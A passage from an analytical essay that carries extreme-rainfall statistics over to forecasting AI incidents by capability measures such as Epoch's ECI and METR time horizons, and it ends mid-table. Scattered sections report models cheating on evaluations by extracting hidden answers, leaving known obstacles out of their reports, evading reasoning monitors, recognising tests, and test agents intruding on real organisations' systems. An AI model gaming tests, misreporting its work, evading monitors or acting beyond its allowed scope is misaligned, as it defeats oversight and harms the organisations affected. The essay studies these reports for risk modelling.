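The schedule has since slipped. In February 2026 NOAA still listed both volumes on its information page and promised preliminary estimates for the 48 contiguous states early in the year, followed by 60 days of public review. In May the agency moved the preliminary estimates to September and did not mention Volume 2 separately. Sommer (2026), in *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps*, still expected the preliminary estimates by September and said the atlas would reflect future as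 well as past changes. In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether NOAA had met that date and whether the release would include projections. Volume 2 is therefore best treated as planned, with no dependable publication date.

The delay affects long-lived designs more than it affects Volume 1's accuracy. If the world warms by 0.25 °C a decade and extreme rainfall increases by 7 percent per degree, an estimate of current extreme rainfall will be less than 2 percent too low after ten years, the longest interval that NOAA plans between updates. After fifty years it will be about 9 percent too low, so a culvert meant to last that long would need an allowance for later warming in addition to the Volume 1 estimate.

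### What a few Texas storms can do

The 2018 volume of Atlas 14 raised rainfall benchmarks west of San Antonio by 30 to 40 percent. Since then, the rain behind the 2025 Guadalupe River flood and the four-day totals at Uvalde and Sabinal in 2026 have both ranked as 1,000-year events. Matthew Berg, a risk consultant quoted by KEDT, thinks the models underestimate the risk there and expects the two storms to raise the next estimates.

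The invented rain gauge shows how large that effect can be. Its true 100-year daily rainfall is 129 mm, and its true 1,000-year rainfall is 164 mm. Suppose a fit to fifty years of typical data recovers the true distribution exactly, and then a 164 mm storm arrives in year 51. The analyst refits the GEV distribution by L-moments.

| Data used | New 100-year estimate at the gauge (mm) |
|---|---|
| This gauge only | 152 |
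| Ten gauges pooled, storm recorded at this one only | 134 |
| Ten gauges pooled, storm recorded at all of them | 152 |

With one gauge, the estimate rises by 18 percent, the same increase that 2.4 °C of warming would cause at 7 percent per degree. The storm's estimated return period falls from 1,000 years to 155 years, although the climate at the gauge has not changed. Pooling data from several gauges reduces the jump if the storm hits only one of them, but not if it covers the whole region. Around Houston, the steep increases in the 2018 estimates came from several enormous storms, including Harvey.

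Errors in the archive can also hide extremes. NOAA found that an observer at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, wrote down 11.10 inches of rain during Hurricane Floyd in 1999, but the archive listed 1.10. The agency is now searching old reports for other missing extremes.

The two Texas storms are therefore good reason to revise the estimates but weaker evidence of a trend. If Texas had 100 areas with independent storms, at least one would get a 1,000-year rain in about 10 percent of years, and checking several storm durations would increase the figure. Two such rains in the same part of the state in successive years are harder to dismiss as chance. State climatologist John Nielsen-Gammon expects warming to increase extreme rainfall, but he told KEDT that better measurement and modelling may explain part of the earlier rise west of San Antonio.

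In a non-stationary model, large storms near the end of a record raise the fitted trend as well as the average, so they could increase Atlas 15's estimate of current rainfall more than they would increase a stationary estimate. Attribution researchers often leave out the storm that prompted their study to avoid selection bias. A national atlas covers every site, so it can include such storms without that bias, provided that NOAA does not time its regional updates to follow disasters.

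### Comparing the three forms of rule

The simplest rule adds a fixed percentage to a stationary estimate. England's older 20 percent allowance worked this way, and Broward County, Florida, expects storms to bring 13 to 20 percent more rain by mid-century, according to WLRN's *How much rain can Florida take?* (2026). Australia instead gives a rate per degree of warming, so the allowance depends on the amount of warming. Volume 1 of Atlas 15 replaces the stationary estimate with a non-stationary one, and Volume 2 adds factors by degree of warming.

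Suppose all rainfall quantiles at the invented gauge truly increase by 7 percent per degree of warming, and an engineer wants a drain to meet a 100-year standard. The table shows the return period of the drain's design rainfall at each level of warming.

| Warming since the baseline | True 100-year rainfall (mm) | Return period after adding 20% | Return period after adding 8% per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
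| 1 °C | 138 | 283 | 108 |
| 2 °C | 148 | 151 | 117 |
| 3 °C | 158 | 84 | 127 |
| 4 °C | 169 | 49 | 138 |

The fixed percentage is too high if warming is small and too low if it is large. The rate per degree stays close to the intended standard if the engineer chooses the right level of warming.

Neither rule allows for local differences. After two degrees of warming, a drain designed for an increase of 8 percent per degree would have a 235-year standard if the true local rate were 3 percent, and a 42-year standard if it were 14 percent. A fully non-stationary local estimate could in principle correct both errors. But with a standard error of 20 percentage points per degree, as at the single gauge discussed earlier, it would typically be more accurate than the 8 percent rule only if the true rate were below −12 or above 28 percent.

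Pooling data from neighbouring gauges improves a local trend estimate only up to a point. If the gauges' yearly maxima had an average correlation of 0.1, no number of them would give more information than ten independent gauges. The standard error would then be at least 6 percentage points, and the local estimate would be more accurate than the published rate only where the true rate was below about 2 percent or above about 14 percent. For many sites, using a published rate loses little accuracy, because the local trend is too uncertain to use.

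The simpler rules also have administrative advantages. A small town can multiply by a published percentage without hiring a statistician, and a reviewer can check the result in a minute. Local fits can treat similar places differently. About a third of the stations in the global study by Westra and colleagues had negative estimated trends, and a town with one of these might build smaller drains than its neighbour only because of sampling error. With local fits, a developer could also try several covariates and submit the one that gave the cheapest design.

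If a drain fails and the case reaches court, an engineer can defend using the official rainfall figure more easily than a personal choice of covariate. This protection can keep an outdated figure in use. Many codes and floodplain rules cite Atlas 14, and NOAA lets the bodies that write them decide how to apply Atlas 15. Until they do, an engineer who expects heavier rain may have to persuade a client to pay for more than the code requires.

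## Capability measures as covariates for AI incidents

Australia's rainfall rule ties the allowance to the amount of warming, regardless of when that warming occurs. An analyst of AI incidents (events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does) could similarly use an index of AI capability as the covariate in the Poisson model described earlier, which adjusts for exposure.

Severity could also depend on the capability index, for example through the scale of a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the losses. If AI development slowed, a model based on the date would keep predicting a rising rate of incidents per unit of exposure, while the rate predicted from capability would level off. But researchers measure AI capability in several ways, none as reliable as temperature measurements.

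### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI systems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining dozens of benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which requires no assumptions about how capability changes with time or training.

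The statistics come from educational testing, where they allow examiners to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1/{1 + exp[−α(C − D)]},

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A computer estimates all of these together from a large table of scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes two models as reference points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

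The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 167 should score about 99 percent on the first and 85 percent on the second. Ten more ECI points would add less than one percentage point on ARC-AGI and about eight on WeirdML. At the top of the scale, the index therefore depends on the newest and hardest tests.

Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90 percent interval from 121 to 130. It scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the 90 percent interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval covers more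 than five months of progress. Old scores can also shift slightly when Epoch refits the index.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses hours instead of points. It estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1/{1 + exp[−β log₂(h/t)]}.

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 65 percent of 8-hour tasks and 35 percent of 32-hour ones. It should have an 80 percent chance of success on tasks about 3 hours long. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that five points on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

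By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used then. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to a press account relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

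Cheating is a more serious problem than task length. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such attempts. That range spans more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at recent rates.

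Neither scoring rule is clearly right for modelling incidents. If METR counts cheating on a test as success, the covariate measures a model's tendency to break rules as well as its capability. Cheating resembles some of the behaviour that leads to incidents, so the analyst would be using one kind of misbehaviour to help predict another.

The record also has a break in January, when METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The 14 models measured both ways can link the old series to the new one. Hydrologists use the same remedy when a new organization takes over a damage record.

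Performance on real work looks worse than the horizon implies. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by October 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) were completing 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under the curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 81 percent of 3-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from similar data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. However, OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks could have changed, and staff may have given the agents harder ones as the models improved.

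### Cyber tests and training compute

The UK government's AI Security Institute applies the time-horizon idea to hacking by estimating how long a task would take a human expert. In May 2026 it reported that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trend. For incidents that involve break-ins, hacking ability is closer to the cause than ordinary programming ability is.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contains almost none. An earlier version used about fifteen, and Epoch AI concluded from it that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. An unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki puts the model about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The Cyber ECI can show such jumps but not long-term progress, because Epoch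 AI scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

Cyber benchmarks also become outdated quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. The model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, avoids the faults of tests. Globaia says it has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The same page also gives a doubling time of nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, but the faster rate fits better with its figure of a more than 10,000-fold rise since 2020. A bigger difficulty, noted in a comment by Epoch AI's staff, is that compute data are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones. Those models are likely to matter most for new kinds of incident.

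### The measures against the five tests

The table judges each measure by the tests for a flood covariate.

| Test | ECI | METR horizon | Cyber measures | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a mechanism | Weak for most specific harms | Plausible for agents working alone | Good for hacking | Indirect |
| Has a long enough record | From 2023 | From 2019, with gaps | Short | Long, but with recent models missing |
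| Varies differently from the calendar | Hardly | Hardly | Some jumps | Hardly |
| Holds outside the fitted range | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Someone can forecast it | Roughly, for a year or so | Roughly, for a year or so | Poorly | Best, because companies plan data centres years ahead |

The third row shows the biggest obstacle to finding a better covariate than the date. Epoch lists 13 models that led its index in turn between September 2024 and June 2026, and their scores have a correlation of 0.99 with their release dates. If a statistical model of incidents includes both the leading score and the date, the standard error of the score's coefficient is about seven times what it would be without that correlation. Offsetting this would take about fifty times as much data.

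A change in the pace of capability growth would help to separate the two, and one may have begun. Globaia reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models, released and unreleased, improved by about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. The 95 percent interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8 times, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so an analyst using compute as the covariate would have missed the acceleration.

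The same change makes the covariate harder to forecast. If the hazard doubles for every ten ECI points, a year of progress at 14 points would multiply it by 2.6, and a year at 29 points by 7.5. OpenAI's internal figure for recent progress is 16.4 points a year, which would give a factor of 3.1.

### No equivalent of Clausius–Clapeyron

We know of no theory that gives the size, mathematical form or even direction of the change in the rate or severity of AI incidents as capability increases. A more capable system can do more damage, but it may also make fewer mistakes. For extreme rainfall, by contrast, researchers could use thermodynamics to estimate an increase of about 7 percent per degree of warming before checking any gauge records. The global data then agreed with that estimate.

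The choice of formula matters a great deal. Epoch considers the ECI linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other quantities may not be linear in it. Suppose the incident rate per unit of use doubles as the ECI rises from 150 to 160. Three analysts fit that doubling exactly. The first assumes that the rate rises by a fixed amount per point, the second by a fixed percentage per point, and the third by a fixed amount per hour of METR's time horizon, which doubles every five ECI points.

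| ECI | Straight line in points | Constant percentage per point | Straight line in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 160 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 170 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 180 | 4 | 8 | 22 |

At 14 points a year, going from 160 to 180 takes less than a year and a half. At 180, the highest forecast is more than five times the lowest. A modeller of extreme rainfall faces the same kind of choice but can use physics to rule out some answers.

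### A general score and a particular harm

The ECI is useful because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 0.68 still leaves more than half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other. Highly specialised models can also score low overall despite being very capable in their own field.

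AI agents' success rates can vary widely by task, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee.

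Some harms also need several abilities at once. A hacker has to find a flaw and then build an attack that exploits it, so a model that is excellent at building attacks may add little until it can also find flaws. An average of many benchmarks would rise steadily through the point where the attack becomes possible, so it would not show the change. The reservoir index has the same weakness, because it stays level while a dam goes from holding back every flood to overflowing.

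### Frontier models and deployed systems

The frontier score is the score of the most capable model at a given date, but incidents can involve any system in use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Instant within two weeks of each other in 2026, with ECI scores of 161.7 and 143.6. That gap equals more than 15 months of progress at the frontier. If most people use cheaper models, the frontier score overstates what their systems can do.

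Zvi stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that companies use unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones, so a covariate built from public products can also be too low. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were taking part in a cyber evaluation, not serving customers. Such a covariate would not describe the systems behind an incident like this.

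The software around a model also changes what it can do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with standard software and 99.9 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Safeguards reduce what a model can do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of tasks to an older model when Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested it. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards, and as Mythos 5.2, with looser ones for approved organisations. An analyst studying misuse by the public needs the score with safeguards on, but may need the score with them off to study accidents inside a laboratory.

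Capability is correlated with the date, but systems in use during the same month vary widely in capability. An analyst who knew how many incidents each system caused and how much people used it could therefore estimate the effect of capability with the date held constant. Companies would have to publish usage figures for each system.

Even then, an AI agent's autonomy and permissions could matter more than its capability score. Suppose an agent makes a damaging mistake in one task out of 1,000, and a person checks 90 percent of its work and catches every mistake there. Damage occurs in one task in 10,000. Its successor makes half as many mistakes, so the company trusts it more and checks only 20 percent of its work. Damage now occurs in one task in 2,500, four times as often as before, because the drop in checking outweighs the drop in mistakes.

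Agents' use can grow even faster than their freedom. OpenAI's agents went from doing 0.5 eight-hour working days of work per researcher per day to doing 5.7. If use grew elevenfold while the ECI rose by ten points, and the hazard per hour of use stayed the same, an analyst who left out use would attribute the whole increase in incidents to capability and report that the incident rate rises 27 percent per ECI point.

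Anthropic has data that are more like river gauge readings. According to Globaia, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and a monitor blocked one action in 47,000. This is a rate per unit of exposure, and it doesn't depend on anyone reporting harm. But the company can change the monitor's sensitivity, which would look like a change in the agents' behavior.

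### Whether abler systems behave worse

Developers' tests of successive models have had mixed results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 matched or outperformed its recent models on most alignment measures, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

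These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers change the training and the safeguards at the same time. OpenAI, for example, adjusted which requests the GPT-6.2 models refuse after finding that the models had become easier to trick into harmful answers. A hydrologist would have the same trouble with a basin where a city grew and a dam opened in the same decade. The tests also measure behaviour, which is only one influence on how often incidents happen and how severe they are.

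The better results may also overstate how well the models behave. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested than it had found for the model's predecessor. If models behave better when they recognise a test, and more capable models recognise tests more often, alignment scores could improve without any change in how models behave in ordinary use. Incident records would also be distorted if models became better at evading monitors. If harmful acts rose by 50 percent while the share that monitors caught fell from 60 to 40 percent, the number of recorded incidents would not change.

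*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the release of Claude Mythos. This is good evidence that a jump in cyber capability can affect events outside the laboratory, but weak evidence of harm. Disclosure often lets defenders fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, so more disclosures now could mean fewer break-ins later.

More capable AI systems might also make fewer small mistakes but cause larger losses when something does go wrong. Warming had a similar effect on the mountain river, where it lowered the typical yearly peak but raised the 100-year flood. Because the number of incidents could fall while the worst losses grow, an analyst needs one capability coefficient for how often incidents happen and another for how large they are.

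## Extrapolating AI incidents by capability instead of date

Estimating those coefficients requires a record of incidents, and the public records come mostly from the news. For the AI Incident Database (AIID), volunteers submit reports of "harms or near harms" from AI systems in real use, and editors group them into numbered incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents in the database as of October 2025, based on 5,300 reports. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had reached 1828.

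### What enters the records

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news automatically, had listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards by September 2026. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and even a warning counts. Of the 17 newest entries at the time, eight were hazards, and two of those covered what appears to be the same call by AI executives to slow development. *RiskNet* (2026), a research dataset also built from news, has 54,386 incidents, about 30 times as many as the AIID. Because these databases define and collect incidents so differently, none of their totals measures how much harm AI does.

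*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. If each filter passes 80 percent of the cases that reach it, 26 percent of harms enter the database. Raising each pass rate to 90 percent increases that share to 53 percent, which doubles the count with no change in harm.

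Reporting was still changing in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new AIID entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). About 210 more followed in the next three and a half months. But at least 47 of the 148 incidents happened before 2026, and at least 15 came from a deliberate search of local news in Kosovo. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the database's staff chose to research.

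The clearest check on the AIID comes from California, where companies testing driverless cars must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AIID's driverless-car incidents month by month. The correlation was 0.123, so one series accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Part of the mismatch may arise because the AIID also includes cases from other states and cases involving Teslas under human supervision. Even so, an analyst with only the AIID's monthly counts would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose and fell.

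Developers hold fuller data on their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse it, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. A draft European code of practice would have had companies report the chain of events and root cause of serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still treats the scope of compulsory reporting as an open question. Each new duty to report would abruptly raise the share of incidents recorded, so an analyst would have to treat the date it took effect as a break in the series.

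### Severity ratings

The main set of severity ratings is MIT's AI Incident Tracker, in which a language model rates each incident from the AIID's reports on ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used the version of 10 June 2026, which covers 1,498 incidents. The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

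For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newly selected model and revised instructions, which could change the ratings even if the incidents stay the same.

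Nobody appears to have published a fit of a generalized Pareto or other heavy-tailed distribution to the severity of AI incidents. Among the nearest published fits, *RiskNet* reports a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 for the number of news reports per incident. If that exponent describes the probability density, as is usual, it corresponds to a generalized Pareto shape of about 0.65, close to the 0.70 for hurricane losses. But the number of news reports measures attention rather than severity, and a celebrity deepfake can attract far more attention than a wrongly refused benefit claim.

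*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fitted distributions to the severity of errors made by 21 downloadable language models. A stretched exponential, whose tail is lighter than a power law's, fitted best for 13 of them, and a pure power law for none. The errors came from tests and were scored on a severity scale with only eight levels above zero, so the study could not establish how the tail behaves beyond the top level. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a theory of how sudden jumps in AI systems could produce heavy tails, but notes that data are scarce.

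In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see signs that the tail is getting heavier. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) They contrast a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blamed false statements by Google's AI search for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. These cases are weak evidence, because the largest loss on record tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the distribution stays the same. With a shape parameter of 0.7, ten times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about five times as big.

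### The model

The capability model multiplies the three factors behind any disaster count, and lets the hazard depend on a capability index, C:

recorded incidents in year t = E_t × r_t × exp(a + b·C_t).

Exposure, E, could be the number of tasks that AI systems carry out, and r is again the recorded share. For severity, the analyst counts only incidents that cost more than some threshold. The chance that the loss exceeds the threshold by more than y is then

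[1 + ξy/σ_t]^(−1/ξ), with σ_t = exp(c + d·C_t).

In a heavy tail, the effects of b on frequency and d on size multiply, so growth in both can greatly increase the number of very large losses. If the rate and the scale both double every ten points and the shape is 0.7, a ten-point rise multiplies that number by about 2 × 2^(1/0.7), or 5.4.

Abraham and colleagues fitted a count model of this kind to 296 deepfake incidents, without a capability term. They measured exposure by the number of GitHub users who had starred, or bookmarked, eight deepfake programs, and used Google searches to adjust for media attention. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. But stars are a rough measure of use. If each user started making ten times as many fakes, the increase would appear in the model as a higher risk per unit of exposure.

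### Whether the capability effect is positive

Trout and colleagues compiled yearly indices of AI incidents and AI use for 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew 3.8-fold and use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. Over roughly the same period, the leading ECI score rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Ignoring exposure gives b = ln(3.77)/24, or 0.055, so incidents double every 12.5 points. But dividing incidents by use first gives b = ln(0.196)/24, or −0.068, so incidents per unit of use halve about every ten points.

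Neither figure is a sound estimate of b. There are only three yearly values, and the incident index mixes news reports with lawsuits, banned accounts and removed content, so it partly counts harm that companies prevented. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the media increasingly ignore routine failures. If the share of incidents that gets recorded had fallen by 80 percent, the true rate per unit of use would not have changed. Still, the data show that b can't be assumed to be positive, although the examples below assume it is for illustration.

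### Why date and capability fit equally well

The leading ECI score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, in nearly a straight line. If it rises by exactly 15 points a year, then C_t = C_0 + 15t, and

exp(a + b·C_t) = exp(a + b·C_0 + 15b·t).

The right-hand side is a model with the date as its only covariate. A rate that doubles every ten capability points is then the same as one that grows 2.8-fold every year, and no amount of past data can distinguish them. Their predictions differ only if the pace of capability growth changes. The table shows how many times today's rate each model predicts after two years.

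| Future pace (points a year) | Date model | Capability model |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 | 8 | 64 |

The real scores do not rise in a perfectly straight line, but the deviations are too small to help separate the effect of capability from that of date. The leading score rose by about 25 points and has a correlation of 0.99 with date, so it typically strays from the line by about one point. A one-point deviation would change the incident rate by 7 percent. The AIID has been adding about 60 incidents a month, and chance alone makes such a count vary by 13 percent.

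A lasting change of pace would be easier to detect. If the pace doubled to 30 points a year, the rate of recorded incidents would rise in one year from 50 a year to about 141 under the date model and 400 under the capability model. But AI use and news coverage could surge at the same time, and without good figures for both, an analyst could mistake the surge for an effect of capability.

### Comparing systems in use at the same time

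Comparing systems in use in the same month removes the date from the problem. For system i in month t, the model becomes

ln(expected incidents) = ln(E_it) + a_t + b·C_i.

The term a_t takes a separate value each month, so it absorbs whatever affects all systems alike, such as a new reporting law or a surge of media interest. The estimate of b therefore depends only on differences between systems in the same month.

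Suppose two AI agents have ECI scores of 144 and 162. In one month the weaker agent causes 40 recorded incidents. The stronger agent does a quarter as much work and causes 35, so its rate per task is 3.5 times as high. The estimate of b is ln(3.5)/18, or 0.070, with a standard error of

√(1/40 + 1/35)/18 = 0.013.

Seventy-five incidents therefore give a fairly precise estimate, provided that the two agents differ only in capability.

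The two agents probably differ in other ways too. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability and age. The results varied dramatically, apparently because of the developers' safeguards. If such differences typically double or halve a system's incident rate, the standard error from two agents rises from 0.013 to about 0.055. Recording more incidents from the same two agents would barely reduce it. Using twenty systems whose scores have a standard deviation of 7 points would reduce it to about 0.022.

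Customers may also give the stronger agent riskier work. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses a formula for how strong a hidden factor must be to explain a rate ratio R completely:

R + √[R(R − 1)].

For R = 3.5 this is about 6.5. A hidden factor would have to be at least 6.5 times as common in the stronger agent's work and raise the chance of an incident at least 6.5-fold. Permission to move money or delete files might well meet both conditions.

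The comparison therefore needs several kinds of data for every system:

- the exact version and its capability score with its usual safeguards on;
- the number of tasks or hours of work each month, by type of task;
- the permissions it had and how much of its work people checked;
- incidents and near misses, logged by the same rule for all systems.

Public databases are far from supporting this comparison. Of the first 122 titles in the AIID's batch for May to July 2026, only one names a specific language model version, GPT-4o. Many describe an image or voice only as "purportedly" AI-generated. Companies that run several models side by side have most of the data the comparison requires, and could publish the incident rates without revealing anything about their customers.

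### A forecast for 30 more points

Suppose an analyst estimates b at 0.069 with a standard error of 0.035, so that the rate per unit of use doubles every ten points. Thirty more points multiply it by exp(30 × 0.069), or 8. The 95 percent range is

exp[30 × (0.069 ± 1.96 × 0.035)],

or about 1 to 63. A team that now sees 20 incidents a year could see anything from 20 to about 1,250 with the same amount of use. The table assumes that the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year.

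| Points ahead | Time | Central multiplier | 95% range | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 months | 1.4 | 1.0–2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 8 months | 2.0 | 1.0–4.0 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 1 year | 2.8 | 1.0–7.9 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 2 years | 8.0 | 1.0–63 | 14 |

The last column averages over the error in b, which raises the expected number of incidents, just as error in the location parameter raised the expected number of floods. If the future score were also uncertain, at 30 ± 8 points, the two-year range would widen to about 0.7 to 87.

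A standard error of 0.035 in b is a reasonable guess for public data, and a larger database would not reduce it much, because it allows for uncertainty about how fast exposure and reporting grew. Ordinary regression software treats that growth as known. With 600 incidents spread over 25 points of progress, it would report a standard error of about 0.006, and the range for 30 points would shrink to between 6 and 11. At 15 points a year, an error of 0.035 in b corresponds to misjudging the yearly growth of exposure times reporting by a factor of 1.7. In the indices that Trout and colleagues built, leaving out a single data series could put the 2025 ratio of incidents to use anywhere from 11 to 31 percent of its 2023 value.

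### Failures of a new kind

A model fitted to scams, fake images and invented legal citations describes only those kinds of incident. In 2026, AI agents in several safety and security tests went beyond the test and acted on the systems of real organisations. These incidents form a second population, as rain floods do on a river where snowmelt causes most yearly peaks. A model fitted to the earlier record would not have predicted them, however good the fit.

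An analyst can give the new incidents their own rate and coefficients, but will have very little data at first. Five incidents in the first year are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 a year, and they give almost no information about b. The count also depends on how events are grouped into incidents. In late October 2026, agents that a testing firm was evaluating were involved in three events at Epoch AI, which the AIID filed as one incident. Hydrologists similarly have to decide whether two crests from one storm count as one flood or two.

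The usual covariates also fit these cases badly. Hours of testing would be a better measure of exposure than customer use for an agent in a test. Epoch AI's incident report did not name the models, so outsiders cannot assign them an ECI score.

### Safeguards that respond to incidents

People react to AI incidents. Uber, for example, suspended its driverless programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Abraham and colleagues found that AIID reports of driverless-car incidents rose sharply after that death and an earlier one involving a Tesla, then returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. A model fitted just before either response would have predicted too many incidents.

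The model can still be useful despite this objection, because its estimate already includes past responses. If developers have always added safeguards as capability grew, b measures the net effect of both. The forecast then assumes that safeguards will keep pace as they did before. This assumption is more plausible for driverless cars, which a few licensed companies operate, than for deepfake software, which thousands of people have copied. In the adjusted deepfake series, the level stayed high for all 43 months after the March 2022 jump.

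An analyst could add safeguards as a second covariate, but separating their effect from that of capability would require comparing systems with the same model but different safeguards.

### Severity by judgement, and limits on losses

The severity half of the model needs amounts, such as dollars lost or people injured, but most public records have only ratings. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by the database's editors, calls uncertainty in incident reports unavoidable, including uncertainty about the extent of harm. A rating scale also has a top level, so a disaster ten times worse than the previous worst may get the same rating.

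Rating errors can create a trend as well. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents are truly severe, and raters recognise 80 percent of these but also mark 3 percent of the others as severe. They report about 45 severe incidents. If more minor incidents then raise the total to 2,000, the raters report about 75, although the number of truly severe incidents is still 20.

When losses are measured in dollars, the shape parameter becomes the main difficulty. Suppose AI systems cause 20 losses above $1 million each year, and the scale parameter is $2 million. A 30-point increase in capability multiplies the rate by 8 and doubles the scale. The table gives the frequency of losses above $100 million.

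| Shape | Now | After 30 points |
|---|---|---|
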